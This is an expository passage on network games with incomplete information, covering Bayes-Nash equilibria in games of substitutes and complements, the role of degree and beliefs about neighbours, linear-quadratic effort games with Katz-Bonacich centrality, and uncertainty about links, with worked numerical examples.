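In both kinds of game, a player with more neighbours has an expected payoff at least as high as a player with fewer, if neighbours' actions are beneficial. Bob can copy whatever Ann does, and his fourth neighbour can only help him. In the book game, people with many friends buy less often than people with few and may end up without a book, but their expected payoff is still at least as high.

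When people care about the average of their neighbours' actions, a neighbour who does nothing lowers the average, so the condition fails. Everybody expects the same average, but the average over more neighbours varies less, so degree matters only through risk. If the benefit of acting is a concave function of the average, rising more and more slowly, less variation is an advantage and people with more neighbours are more inclined to act. If the function is convex, they are less inclined to act, and if it is linear, degree makes no difference.

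### The book game with a known cost

Let the book cost 25/64, or about 0.39, for everyone, and let people decide whether to buy it before they know who their friends will be. As before, a person buys when the chance that no friend does is above the cost. If each friend buys with probability q, the condition for someone with k friends is

$$(1-q)^k > \tfrac{25}{64}$$

The left-hand side falls as k rises, so there is a threshold degree. People with fewer neighbours than the threshold buy, those with more don't, and those exactly at the threshold may mix.

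Suppose first that each friend has degree 1 or 2 with equal probability. If people with one friend buy and people with two don't, q is 1/2. A person with one friend then buys, because the chance that the friend doesn't buy is 1/2, which is above 25/64. A person with two friends doesn't buy, because the chance that neither friend buys is 1/4, which is below 25/64. These strategies are therefore an equilibrium with a threshold of 1.

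Now let each friend have degree 2 or 3 with equal probability. If everyone with two friends bought, q would again be 1/2, and the chance of 1/4 would be too low to make them buy. If nobody bought, everyone would want to. People with two friends must therefore buy with some probability s that leaves them indifferent. Since only half of all friends have degree 2, q is s/2, and

$$\left(1-\tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{25}{64}, \qquad 1-\tfrac{s}{2} = \tfrac58, \qquad s = \tfrac34$$

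Someone with three friends does not buy, because the chance that none of them buys is $(5/8)^3$, or about 0.24. The threshold has risen from 1 to 2, but a friend now buys with probability 3/8 instead of 1/2.

The two changes are consistent because they concern different people. The threshold describes what a person with a given degree does, and people with two friends have gone from never buying to buying three times in four. They do this only because each of their friends is now less likely to buy. The chance that neither friend buys had to rise from 1/4 to 25/64 before they were willing to buy at all. Friends are less likely to buy because they have more friends of their own to wait for, and the population no longer includes people with a single friend, who always bought.

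After the change, the expected payoff of someone with two friends falls from 0.75 to 0.61, but the population average rises from 0.66 to 0.67 because people have more friends.

No other symmetric equilibrium exists in either case. If friends were more likely to buy, people of every degree would be equally or less likely to buy, so at most one value of q can be consistent with the behaviour it produces.

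Outcomes are worse when people can't see the network. If they can see it, then in a pure equilibrium no two buyers are friends and everyone has access to a book. If everyone has one or two friends and knows only their own number, half of the buyers have a friend who also bought a book. A quarter of the people with two friends end up without access to one, because both friends were also waiting for someone else to buy.

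### An equilibrium that disappears on the star

On a visible star of six people, the book game has one pure equilibrium where only the person in the middle buys and another where only the five at the edge buy. Someone who knew everyone's payoffs and links therefore still couldn't predict whether the best-connected person would buy or free-ride.

Now suppose people know only their own degree. On a star with five people at the edge, half of all link ends are at the middle and half at the edge, so assume everyone believes a friend is equally likely to have degree 1 or 5. For only the middle person to buy in equilibrium, buying must be worthwhile for someone with five friends but not for someone with one. Under that strategy, each friend buys with probability 1/2, so the chance that no friend buys is 1/32 for the person with five friends and 1/2 for a person with one. At a cost of 25/64 both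 would want to switch, and no other cost makes both of them content. The middle person buying alone is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and in the only remaining symmetric equilibrium the five people at the edge buy.

This depends on people not drawing conclusions from their own degree. In a star of six people, someone with one friend who knew that the network was a star would realise that this friend was in the middle. They could then expect the friend to buy, and both equilibria would exist again. The belief in the example makes more sense in a large random network where one person in six has five friends and everyone else has one.

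### Adding links when actions are substitutes

The change in the book example is one case of a general result. Suppose neighbours become better connected, so that for any number d, a neighbour is at least as likely as before to have more than d links. In a two-action game with substitutes and independent degrees, the threshold then rises or stays the same, and the probability that each neighbour acts falls or stays the same.

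If each neighbour became more likely to act, people of every degree would act no more often than before. Their neighbours would also have more links than before, and people with more links act less. Both effects would make neighbours less likely to act, a contradiction. So the probability q that a neighbour acts cannot rise, and with a lower q, people of any given degree act at least as often as before.

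Galeotti and colleagues also treat changes that make some neighbours better connected and others worse connected. The effect then depends on how many neighbours lie below the threshold. Suppose every friend has three friends, and the network then changes so that half of them have one friend and half have five. The average is still three, but each friend's probability of buying rises from 0.27 to 0.5, because those with one friend now buy for certain. The table shows the equilibria at a cost of 25/64.

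| Degrees of friends, equally likely | Who buys | Chance that a friend buys | Share of all people who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Everyone with 1 friend | 0.50 | 67% |
| 2 or 3 | Three quarters of those with 2 friends | 0.38 | 45% |
| 3 only | 27% of everyone | 0.27 | 27% |
| 1 or 5 | Everyone with 1 friend | 0.50 | 83% |

The last two columns differ because people with few friends are a larger share of the population than of other people's friends.

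### Adding links when actions are complements

In the example of the future diplomats, learning a language lowers a player's payoff by 1.2 and raises it by 1 for each contact who also learns it. If each contact learns it with probability q, a player who will have k contacts learns it when kq is above 1.2.

If contacts have degree 1 or 2 with equal probability, nobody learns the language in equilibrium. A person with one contact would never gain enough from learning it. A person with two contacts would need q to be at least 0.6, but q can't exceed 0.5 if people with one contact don't learn.

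If contacts have degree 2 or 3, "nobody learns" is still an equilibrium, but the game has two other pure equilibria. In one, everyone learns the language, since learning is then worth 2 even to a person with two contacts. In the other, only people with three contacts learn it. The probability q that a contact learns is then 0.5, so learning is worth 1.5 to people with three contacts and only 1 to those with two.

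Ignorance of the network thus does not guarantee a unique equilibrium when actions are complements, though it can remove some equilibria. Galeotti and colleagues consider a network of two separate groups, one of three people and one of four, in which everyone is linked to all the other members of their own group. With the payoffs of the language example, there are four pure equilibria when people can see the network, because each group can learn the language or not, whatever the other group does. When people know only their own degree and believe that degrees are independent, two equilibria remain, one where all seven people learn and one where nobody does. The three people in the small group can't coordinate on being the only learners, because each thinks a contact probably belongs to the large group.

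Better-connected neighbours tend to raise actions under complements. For example, if only people with three contacts learn in equilibrium, and contacts' degrees then change from 2 or 3 to 3 or 4, q rises from 0.5 to 1 as long as everyone with at least three contacts keeps learning. Even somebody with two contacts would then want to learn. In general, each round of best replies raises actions or leaves them unchanged, until play reaches a new equilibrium in which people of every degree act at least as much as before. Galeotti and colleagues prove this for any number of actions, but their results on adding links under substitutes cover only games with two actions.

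The result concerns neighbours' degrees, and giving people more links doesn't always raise those degrees. Suppose half of the population has two neighbours and half has ten. A neighbour then has degree 10 with probability 5/6. If everyone in the first half instead has eight neighbours, nobody loses a link, but the probability falls to 5/9 because people in the first half now make up a larger share of everyone's neighbours.

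If learning the language costs 8.2, this change destroys the only equilibrium in which anyone is certain to learn it. Before the change, people with ten contacts expected about 8.3 of them to speak the language. Afterwards they expect at most 5.6, unless people with eight contacts also learn it, and those people won't, because the language could never be worth more than 8 to them. Galeotti and Vega-Redondo, in *Strategic analysis in complex networks with local externalities*, study a model where neighbours benefit from one another's effort. They also find that a broad degree distribution, or too low a cost of effort, can make high effort difficult or impossible to sustain.

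### Tipping points

When a game has several equilibria, a small change in expectations can determine which one players reach. In *Diffusion of Behavior and Equilibrium Properties in Network Games* (2007), Jackson and Yariv study a process in which each player best-responds to the average behaviour of the previous period. Its steady states are the equilibria of the one-shot game. Some are stable, meaning that play returns to them after a small disturbance, while others are tipping points, where a small disturbance moves play to a different equilibrium.

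The language game where contacts have degree 2 or 3 has two tipping points. At q = 0.4, people with three contacts are indifferent, and 80 per cent of them learn. At q = 0.6, people with two contacts are indifferent, and 20 per cent of them learn, along with everyone who has three. Below 0.4 the language dies out. Between 0.4 and 0.6 only people with three contacts learn it, and above 0.6 everyone does.

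A campaign that raised the expected share of learners among contacts from zero to 0.3 would therefore have no lasting effect. Raising it to 0.45 would establish the language among people with three contacts, but not beyond them. The mixed equilibria in this game are the unstable ones. In the book game, mixing in equilibrium keeps people with two friends from all buying or all waiting.

Jackson and Yariv also allow private costs, like the private shocks in the strike game. People with the same degree can then make different choices without randomising, and the share who act can change gradually with q instead of jumping at a few values.

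### When degrees are related

Independence is a strong assumption. Galeotti and colleagues cite evidence collected by the physicist Mark Newman that scientists with many co-authors tend to write with others who have many, and that film actors show the same pattern. By contrast, well-connected internet routers and web pages tend to link to poorly connected ones.

Under complements, a positive relation between neighbours' degrees reinforces the effect of degree, because Bob not only has more neighbours than Ann but also expects each of them to be better connected and therefore more active. Under substitutes, a negative relation reinforces it, because Bob expects each neighbour to be poorly connected and therefore more likely to buy the book. In these cases there is still an equilibrium in which activity rises with degree under complements and falls with degree under substitutes. The proof restricts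 the fixed-point argument to strategies with this shape. This works because a best reply to such a strategy can have the same shape, and an average of two such strategies also has it.

But other equilibria may exist alongside it. In the extreme case where people meet only others with the same degree, and acting costs less than the benefit from one active neighbour, any assignment of actions to degrees is an equilibrium, because each person's payoff depends only on the actions of people with the same degree. For example, people with three neighbours can all act while people with four do nothing, or the reverse.

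The same problem arises for substitutes in the star. If a person with one friend knows that the friend has five, neighbours' degrees are negatively related, and there is again an equilibrium in which only the best-connected person buys. Galeotti and colleagues say that two-action games with substitutes have a unique symmetric equilibrium under a negative relation, but their proof covers only equilibria in which actions do not rise with degree.

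If the relation has the wrong sign, the expected pattern can fail. Galeotti and colleagues give an example in which efforts are continuous and complements. People with one neighbour are linked to someone very well connected, while people with two neighbours are linked only to one another. If the well-connected people have enough neighbours and make up nearly the whole population, those with two neighbours make less effort than those with one.

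### Knowing more about the neighbours

A researcher choosing software may know how many co-authors each of their current co-authors has. A player's type then consists of their own degree and the degree of each neighbour. Galeotti and colleagues show that, even if degrees are independent, this extra information can allow equilibria that are ruled out when players know only their own degree.

In their example, everyone has one or two neighbours, and actions are complements. The payoffs depend on how many neighbours act:

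| Neighbours who act | Payoff from not acting | Payoff from acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3 |

In one equilibrium, two people act if each is the other's only neighbour, and everyone else does nothing. People in these isolated pairs know they are in one from their neighbour's degree, and each gets 1 instead of 0.5. Nobody else has a neighbour who acts, so acting would lower their payoff by 1. Some people with one neighbour therefore act and nobody with two does, even though actions are complements.

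When degrees are independent and a neighbour who does nothing has the same effect as having no neighbour there, some equilibrium under complements still has people acting at least as much if they have more neighbours and those neighbours are at least as well connected. In the example, "everyone acts" is such an equilibrium, but the theory no longer rules out equilibria without this pattern. As people learn about neighbours of neighbours and beyond, the game approaches one in which everyone knows the whole arrangement of degrees.

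Sadler (2020), in *Diffusion Games*, studies behaviour that spreads from person to person and finds that, when large cascades are possible, players also learn something about their place in the network from being exposed to the behaviour. The belief P then has to depend on whether and how the behaviour reached the player, as well as on degree. In *Graphon games* (2018), a player's type determines the probability of a link to each other type, so two players with the same expected number of neighbours can still expect different kinds of neighbours.

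### Comparison with a visible network

Full information changes which outcomes are equilibria, even when the players and the game stay the same. *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games* (Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez, 2014) simulates the book game on random networks of 10,000 players who could see what their neighbours had done. Half of the players bought at the start. In each round, a tenth of them updated their choice to the best reply to their neighbours' last actions. Play settled in equilibria of the full-information game.

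In these equilibria, people with more neighbours bought less often, as in the model of Galeotti and colleagues, but the share of buyers fell gradually with degree instead of dropping at a threshold. Cimini and colleagues then tried to impose the threshold equilibrium by fixing everyone below the threshold as a buyer and everyone above it as a non-buyer, and letting only those at the threshold adjust. No run ended in a full-information equilibrium. Once links are visible, a buyer with a neighbour who also bought regrets it, and a non-buyer whose neighbours all waited wants to buy. With complements, the threshold equilibria were a good approximation only in very large networks and for a small range of benefits from acting.

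The simulations also covered players who can see their neighbours. On networks where a few players had very many links, more people bought when poorly connected players were linked to well-connected ones than when they were linked mostly to one another. The well-connected players rarely bought, so their neighbours had to. Poorly connected players who were linked to one another could share books, so fewer purchases were enough.

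*Coordination problems on networks revisited* reports a wider gap between Bayes-Nash and full-information equilibria. In its game, a player acts if the share of neighbours who act reaches the player's own threshold. The full-information equilibria are those that players reach by revising their choices one at a time, starting with half of them acting. The two kinds of equilibrium seemed unrelated, especially when players differed in degree and threshold, and the paper concludes that one should not be used in place of the other.

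The calculation behind this comparison needs correcting. In the paper's formula for the Bayes-Nash equilibria, players respond to the number of neighbours who actually act, which they can't know in this game. Under the paper's best-reply rule, a player acts if the expected share q reaches their threshold. The equilibrium condition is therefore that q equals the fraction of players whose threshold is at most q, which doesn't depend on the degrees.

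The conclusion still holds with the correct condition. Suppose that everyone has four neighbours and a threshold of 0.35, so that a player who sees the network acts if at least two neighbours do. If players know only how many neighbours they will have, there are three symmetric equilibria: nobody acts, everyone acts, or each player acts with probability 0.35. If they see the network, the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players, according to the paper's calculations. In most of these equilibria a minority acts, and its size can take many values. Simulations that start with few players acting settle in one of these equilibria, and more players act at the end when more act at the start.

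These minorities survive because their members can see one another. On a visible network, a closed ring of players can keep acting because each has two neighbours in the ring who act, while every outsider has at most one. Players who know only that they will have four neighbours cannot tell whether they belong to such a ring. The Bayes-Nash equilibrium therefore better predicts choices that people must make before they meet, such as which language to study, while the full-information equilibria better predict choices that people can revise after seeing what their neighbours do.

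## Continuous effort when links or payoffs are uncertain

A student deciding how hard to work chooses an amount of effort, unlike a worker deciding whether to strike or a person deciding whether to buy a book or wait, who each choose between two actions. Economists usually give games with continuous effort a payoff function that makes each player's best reply linear in the neighbours' efforts, so a single matrix equation describes the equilibrium. If students are unsure how much they will gain from working, or who their friends' friends are, the equation has the same form but different entries.

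Let $x_i \ge 0$ be player i's effort. The payoff is

$$u_i = b_ix_i - \tfrac12x_i^2 + \lambda x_i\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$$

The return $b_i$ is the value of a unit of i's effort on its own, and the quadratic term is the cost of i's effort. Each friend's effort makes i's effort more valuable, with strength λ. We assume λ > 0, so efforts are strategic complements. This linear-quadratic game became standard after a 2006 paper by Coralio Ballester, Antoni Calvó-Armengol and Yves Zenou.

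### Effort as a count of walks

Suppose first that everyone knows the network and the returns. Setting the slope of the payoff to zero gives the best reply $x_i = b_i + \lambda\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$. For all players together this is $x = b + \lambda Ax$, so

$$x = (I-\lambda A)^{-1}b = b + \lambda Ab + \lambda^2A^2b + \dots$$

where I is the identity matrix. A walk is a sequence of links that may pass the same player more than once. As Jackson and Zenou note, the entry for i and j in the matrix $A^s$ is the number of walks of length s from i to j. If every return is 1, player i's effort is therefore the number of walks that start at i, with each walk of length s counted as $\lambda^s$. This discounted count is i's Katz-Bonacich centrality.

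Among three students, Bob is friends with Ann and Carol, who are not friends with each other. Ann has one walk of length one, to Bob, and two of length two, because from Bob the walk can continue to Carol or return to Ann. She has two walks of length three and four of length four. With λ = 0.2, her effort is 1 + 0.2 + 2(0.04) + 2(0.008) + …, or 1.30, and Bob's is 1.52.

The sum is finite if λ times the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1, and *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) gives this as the condition for a unique equilibrium. If the product is above 1 and the network is connected, players would keep raising their efforts in response to one another without limit, so no equilibrium exists. Nash's theorem does not apply because effort has no upper bound.

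A ring of five students and a star of five have the same limit, λ = 1/2, but different efforts. At λ = 0.2, everyone on the ring chooses 1.67, while on the star the student in the middle chooses 2.14 and the others 1.43. A school can also use these numbers to decide whom to reward. *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* (2018) calls a player more "key" if a change in that player's return has a larger effect on total effort. On an undirected network, the effect per unit of return is the player's centrality, so a bonus raises total effort 50% more if it goes to the student in the middle of the star than if it goes to one at the edge.

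### Why nobody mixes

Now let players be uncertain about anything at all. Whatever a student believes, the expected payoff of effort x has the form $cx - \tfrac12x^2$, where c is the expected value of a unit of effort, including what friends add to it. If the student randomises, with mean effort m and variance v, the expected payoff is

$$cm - \tfrac12m^2 - \tfrac12v$$

Choosing m for certain is better by v/2. The payoff is strictly concave in the player's own effort, so each type has exactly one best effort and every Bayes-Nash equilibrium is pure. In the strike game without shocks, the payoff was linear in a worker's own average choice, so a worker could be indifferent between striking and working. The quadratic cost removes that indifference. Friends may still be unsure what a student will do, but only because they don't know the student's type.

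### When the returns are uncertain

*Network games with incomplete information* (de Martí Beltran and Zenou, 2015) studies players who know the network but are unsure of the return to effort or of the strength λ. For example, students may know all the friendships in their class but not how much the exam rewards work. Each player receives a private signal that is correlated with the others' signals. The game has a unique Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each player's effort is a weighted combination of several Katz-Bonacich centralities.

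A small example shows where the several centralities come from. Suppose the return is the same for everyone, either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Each student sees a good or bad signal about the return that is right with probability q, and errors are independent. Let r = 2q − 1, which is 0 for a worthless signal and 1 for a perfect one. After a good signal, Ann expects a return of 1 + r/2 and thinks Bob also has a good signal with probability $(1+r^2)/2$. The r is squared because Ann can infer Bob's signal only through the return, and both signals are noisy.

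Let student i choose $m_i + e_i$ after a good signal and $m_i - e_i$ after a bad one. Putting this into the best replies gives two separate systems:

$$m_i = 1 + \lambda\sum_j a_{ij}m_j, \qquad e_i = \frac r2 + \lambda r^2\sum_j a_{ij}e_j$$

The average effort $m_i$ is i's centrality computed with λ. The response to the signal, $e_i$, is r/2 times i's centrality computed with the smaller number $\lambda r^2$. On the star of five with λ = 0.2, the efforts are:

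| Signals | Student in the middle | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2.14 ± 1.07 | 1.43 ± 0.71 |
| Right 75% of the time, the same for all | 2.14 ± 0.54 | 1.43 ± 0.36 |
| Right 75% of the time, private | 2.14 ± 0.30 | 1.43 ± 0.27 |

Signals become half as informative about the return when they go from being perfect to being private and right 75 per cent of the time. But the middle student's response falls by more than two thirds, because the student's signal is also a poor guide to what the four friends have seen. Noise thus reduces the advantage of a central position. The middle student responds 50 per cent more strongly than the others when signals are perfect, but only 14 per cent more strongly when they are private and noisy.

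Private signals do not tighten the condition for uniqueness. The probabilities a student assigns to a friend's possible signals add up to 1, so uncertainty divides the friend's influence among the friend's possible types without adding to it. When λ itself is uncertain, the equilibrium is still unique if the largest possible λ is below the full-information limit. Ann must then consider both Bob's average effort and whether he works hard when λ is high, since his effort is worth more to her then.

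The answers change if people care about fitting in. Rapanos, Sommer and Zenou (2019), in *Imperfect Information, Social Norms, and Beliefs in Networks*, study offenders who don't know, for example, how many police officers are on patrol. Each offender i also loses $\tfrac12\gamma_i(x_i-\bar x_i)^2$ from deviating from the average effort $\bar x_i$ of the people he looks to. With private benefit $\alpha_i x_i$ and private cost $\tfrac12\beta_i x_i^2$, where only $\beta_i$ is uncertain, the best reply is

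$$x_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \gamma_i E_i[\bar x_i]}{E_i[\beta_i] + \gamma_i}$$

The weight on the others' average is always below 1, so the equilibrium is unique however strongly people wish to conform. A new link can also lower effort, which it cannot do in the linear-quadratic game with positive λ. For example, an offender's expected effort falls if he links to someone less active than his present group.

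Better information can also lower expected payoffs. Rapanos and colleagues find that when an offender receives a more informative signal about his own private benefit, his expected payoff rises and his direct neighbour's falls. The better-informed offender adjusts his effort more, so a neighbour who wants to match that effort has more difficulty doing so. Even a signal that everyone sees can lower expected payoffs.

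### When the links are uncertain

Suppose every return is 1 again, and students know who their own friends are but not who else is friends with whom. Chaudhuri, Sarangi and Tzavellas (2023) analyse this game in *Games Under Network Uncertainty*. Nature draws an undirected network from a distribution that everybody knows. Player i's type $t_i$ is row i of the adjacency matrix, and i uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the other rows. Breza, Chandrasekhar and Tahbaz-Salehi had already argued in *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2018) that limited knowledge of the network changes many models' predictions. In their version of this game, however, a player's own links carried no information about anyone else's.

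The best replies are

$$x_i(t_i) = 1 + \lambda\sum_j a_{ij}(t_i)\sum_{t_j}P(t_j\mid t_i)\,x_j(t_j)$$

This is the full-information equation on a larger network whose nodes are types instead of people. With three students and four possible rows each, the larger network has twelve nodes. If Ann's type includes a link to Bob, her node is linked to each type of Bob that she thinks possible, and the strength of each link is the probability she gives that type. These strengths add up to 1 for each friend, so their total is Ann's degree.

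The argument that used the largest degree to prove uniqueness in the strike game also works here, because no degree exceeds n − 1. If λ < 1/(n − 1), there is exactly one equilibrium, whatever the distribution of networks. In the paper's December 2024 revision, Chaudhuri, Jackson and colleagues replace n − 1 with the largest degree in any network that can occur.

The bound is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. Suppose that all networks are equally likely. Each friend of Ann's then has one link to her and, on average, links to half of the other n − 2 players, which makes n/2 friends. The equilibrium effort of a player with d friends is

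$$x(d) = 1 + \frac{\lambda d}{1-\lambda n/2}$$

With ten players the general bound is λ < 0.11, but here a unique equilibrium exists up to λ = 0.2. For λ between these values, ten students who all knew that they were all friends would have no equilibrium, but their efforts stay finite when they don't know this.

### Expected walks, and why averaging gives the wrong answer

Repeated substitution of the best replies again gives a sum over walks:

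$$x_i(t_i) = \sum_{s=0}^{\infty}\lambda^s\beta_i^{(s)}(t_i), \qquad \beta_i^{(s)}(t_i) = \sum_j a_{ij}(t_i)\sum_{t_j}P(t_j\mid t_i)\,\beta_j^{(s-1)}(t_j)$$

with $\beta_i^{(0)} = 1$. The number $\beta_i^{(1)}$ is i's own degree, which i knows. $\beta_i^{(2)}$ is the sum of the degrees that i expects the neighbours to have. From the third step on, i must also consider what the neighbours expect, because their expectations determine their efforts.

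It is tempting to work out Ann's full-information effort on each network she considers possible and take the average. With three students, λ = 0.2 and all eight networks equally likely, that gives the wrong answer:

| Ann's friends | Full-information effort on the two possible networks | Average | Bayes-Nash effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250 or 1.304 | 1.277 | 1.286 |
| 2 | 1.522 or 1.667 | 1.594 | 1.571 |

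The two calculations agree on walks of one and two steps but differ on walks of three. Suppose Ann has two friends, Bob and Carol. Four walks of length three start at Ann if Bob and Carol are not friends, and eight do if they are. The average is six, but $\beta^{(3)}$ is only 4.5. One reason is the walk from Ann to Bob, back to Ann and on to one of her friends. Ann knows she has two friends, but Bob expects her to have 1.5, and his effort depends on that estimate. If Ann has only one friend, Bob overestimates how many she has.

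Chaudhuri and colleagues state in a lemma that the expected number of walks of length $s$ is $(n/2)^s$ in the uniform case, but this leaves out the player's own degree $d$. The count that fits their formula for effort is $d(n/2)^{s-1}$ for every $s \geq 1$.

### Knowing the whole network and still not playing the full-information solution

In another example, an office has a core of senior staff, who work with everyone, and a periphery of juniors, who work only with the seniors. Everyone knows this structure, but not who is in the core or how large it is. All such networks are equally likely. None has exactly one junior, because a lone junior would work with everyone and so be a senior.

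A junior linked to two people, though at the bottom of the hierarchy, has complete information about the network, because those two must be the core and everyone else peripheral. Seniors, at the top, have incomplete information because they are linked to everyone and can't tell which of the others are seniors.

Let $n_c$ and $n_p$ be the numbers of core and peripheral players. The equilibrium efforts are

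$$x_c = \frac{1+\lambda E_c[n_p]}{1-\lambda E_c[n_c-1]-\lambda^2E_c[n_pn_c]}, \qquad x_p = 1+\lambda n_cx_c$$

where $E_c$ is the expectation of a core player. The full-information formulas are the same with the actual numbers in place of the expectations. In an office of seven, a core player expects 3.21 peripheral colleagues and 2.79 other core players, and the expected product $E_c[n_pn_c]$ is 10.97. With λ = 0.1 the efforts are:

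| Core players | Core, full information | Core, Bayes-Nash | Periphery, full information | Periphery, Bayes-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 2.06 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 2.16 | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 2.16 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| 7 | 2.50 | 2.16 | – | – |

Core players always choose 2.16 because they see the same thing in every network. If there is only one core player, the six juniors know that the office is a star, and they would choose 1.17 if everyone knew this. But they also know that the core player doesn't know it and will therefore work harder than the network justifies, so they choose 1.22, the best reply to 2.16. Knowing the network therefore doesn't justify playing its full-information solution if the neighbours don't know it.

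The senior's ignorance raises the office's total payoff from 5.56 to 5.84, although the senior's own payoff falls from 1.45 to 1.40. People ignore the benefit of their effort to their colleagues, so full-information efforts are too low. The efforts that maximise the total payoff are the centralities computed with 2λ. For the senior on the star, this is 2.89, and ignorance raises the senior's effort from 1.70 part of the way there. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that with at least seven players, uncertainty brings efforts closer to the efficient level whenever the core is at most half of the group. With a larger core, it moves them further away.

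### More friends, but not always more effort

In the model of Galeotti and colleagues, when efforts are complements and neighbours' degrees are independent, a player's effort never falls as their degree rises. It can fall when players learn about the rest of the network from their own links. Chaudhuri and colleagues construct an example with ten players and two possible networks. Every player has a different set of neighbours in each network, so they can tell from their own links which one Nature drew. In the second network, player 7 has all the same neighbours as in the first, plus more, but at λ = 0.11 their effort falls from 1.262 to 1.250.

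The reason is that one well-connected friend can raise a student's effort more than two isolated ones, and a student's links may indicate which kind of friends the student has. At λ = 0.2, a student whose only friend is the center of a seven-student star chooses effort 1.58, while a student with two friends who have no other friends chooses 1.52.

Updating can also make effort rise with degree faster than it otherwise would. Let four students form friendships independently with the same probability p, which is 0.2 or 0.8. If they know p, their degrees tell them nothing further about their friends, and effort rises in a straight line with degree. If they think the two values equally likely, a student with three friends concludes that p is almost certainly 0.8, while a student with one friend thinks 0.2 four times as likely. The last column shows what they would do if they knew that p was 0.5.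 With λ = 0.2:

| Friends | p = 0.2, known | p = 0.8, known | p unknown | p = 0.5, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.83 | 1.77 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.00 |

The average probability of a friendship is one half in each of the last two columns, but the gap between the most and least connected students is 0.90 when p is unknown and 0.67 when it is known to be 0.5. Chaudhuri, Jackson and colleagues use a similar example to argue that rational people can hold systematically different views of the same society because they see it from different positions.

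A student's effort can depend on who their friends are as well as how many they have. Suppose the class consists of two groups, and friendships are equally likely within either group but less likely across groups. If the groups are the same size, a friend from the other group encourages more effort than a friend from the student's own group. This is because one of the own-group friend's likely links is to the student, who already knows about it, whereas the other-group friend still has a whole group of likely friends. If the student's own group has at least two more members than the other, an own-group friend encourages more effort. When the prior treats every relabelling of a network as equally likely, students with the same number of friends choose the same effort.

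### Whom to tell about the network

A manager might give one employee a full map of the network and let everyone know who has it. Chaudhuri, Jackson and colleagues ask how this changes total effort when all networks are equally likely.

With three students and λ = 0.2, a student with one friend chooses an effort of 1.277 if that friend has the map and 1.287 if not. A friend with the map can see that the student has no other friends, while a friend without it expects the student to have 1.5 friends and works harder. A student with two friends, however, works harder when one of them has the map, choosing 1.582 instead of the 1.571 chosen when nobody has it. In general, a link to the informed player lowers an uninformed player's effort if the uninformed player has at most n/2 friends.

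Total effort falls with the informed player's degree and rises with the sum of the friends' degrees. Informing a connected player is better than informing an isolated one only if the average degree of the connected player's friends exceeds a cut-off between n/2 and n/2 + 1. In a sparse network nobody may meet this condition, so the best choice can be someone with no links. The map is useless to that person, but giving it to them still raises total effort compared with informing nobody. The others don't know that the informed player is isolated, and think their friends may be working harder because of a link to this player.

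This is quite different from the advice when everyone knows the network, which is to give bonuses to the most central player. It also depends on the uniform prior, under which players expect half of all possible friendships to exist. Few real networks are that dense, so the n/2 cut-off is better read as an illustration than as a rule for managers.

### When uncertainty about links matters less

*On the Asymptotic Convergence of Subgraph Generated Models* (2024) studies networks that form from small random pieces such as links and triangles. As the network grows, the average difference between players' Katz centralities in the realised network and in the expected network tends to zero, so someone who knows only how the network forms can predict full-information efforts well for most players. *Graphon games* shows that when players know their own types but not the realised links, and payoffs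 are linear-quadratic, the symmetric Bayes-Nash equilibrium is exactly the equilibrium of the game on the matrix of link probabilities, extended to a continuum of types.

Distance also limits a player's influence on i, because a player r links away can affect i only through walks of at least r steps. On a ring with λ = 0.2, raising the return of someone five links away by 1 changes i's effort by less than 0.02. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) proves a similar result for games that unfold over time. Correlations between players in these games fall exponentially with distance under a condition that also makes the equilibrium unique.

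Chaudhuri, Jackson and colleagues show that players can reach the full-information equilibrium without knowing the network if the game is repeated. Play converges to that equilibrium when λ is below their bound and each player keeps choosing the best reply to the neighbours' last efforts. In the example with λ = 0.2, three students who are all friends but don't know it start at an effort of 1.571. Once they can see one another's efforts, they move to 1.629, then 1.651, and eventually 1.667. In the strike game with fresh shocks, by contrast, workers who see one another never stop switching.

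This analysis assumes that players' beliefs about the network are right on average. The senior on the star of seven expects a payoff of 2.34 and gets 1.40, but expected and actual payoffs are equal when averaged over all the networks Nature might draw. They need not be equal if the players' model of the game is wrong. In *Game-to-Real Gap*, Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) study network games in which each player plans with a possibly mistaken model of the others, and measure the difference between the cost a player predicts and the cost the player incurs.

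## Players who disagree: beliefs and links in one matrix

In most of the games so far, players see different things but have a common prior. Players can also disagree because they started with different opinions, and the network may then determine whose opinion counts. Golub and Morris (2020), in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, analyse this kind of disagreement using a single matrix that combines the links and the players' beliefs about one another. They build on the idea behind the existence proof, that each type can be treated as a separate player.

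### A private signal redrawn as a ring

Morris (1997), in *Interaction Games*, showed that private information closely resembles a network. In his example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 2 and returns 3 if the other firm also invests and conditions are good for the investor. Firm 1 sees a number from 0 to 99, all equally likely, and conditions are bad for it only if the number is 0. Conditions are always good for firm 2, which sees either the same number as firm 1 or the number one below it, with equal probability (99 counts as one below 0).

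Conditions are good for both firms 99 times in 100, yet in the only equilibrium neither ever invests. Firm 1 doesn't invest when it sees 0. When firm 2 sees 0, it thinks there is an even chance that firm 1 saw 0 too, so investing returns at most 1.5 on average and costs 2. When firm 1 sees 1, it thinks there is an even chance that firm 2 saw 0, so it doesn't invest either. The same reasoning rules out investing at each higher number in turn.

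The same game can be played by 200 firms on a ring with no private information. Each firm plays the investment game with both neighbours, and everyone knows that conditions are bad for one particular firm. That firm doesn't invest, so its neighbours don't, and so on around the ring. The firms in odd positions correspond to the types of firm 1 and those in even positions to the types of firm 2, and a link joins two types that can occur together.

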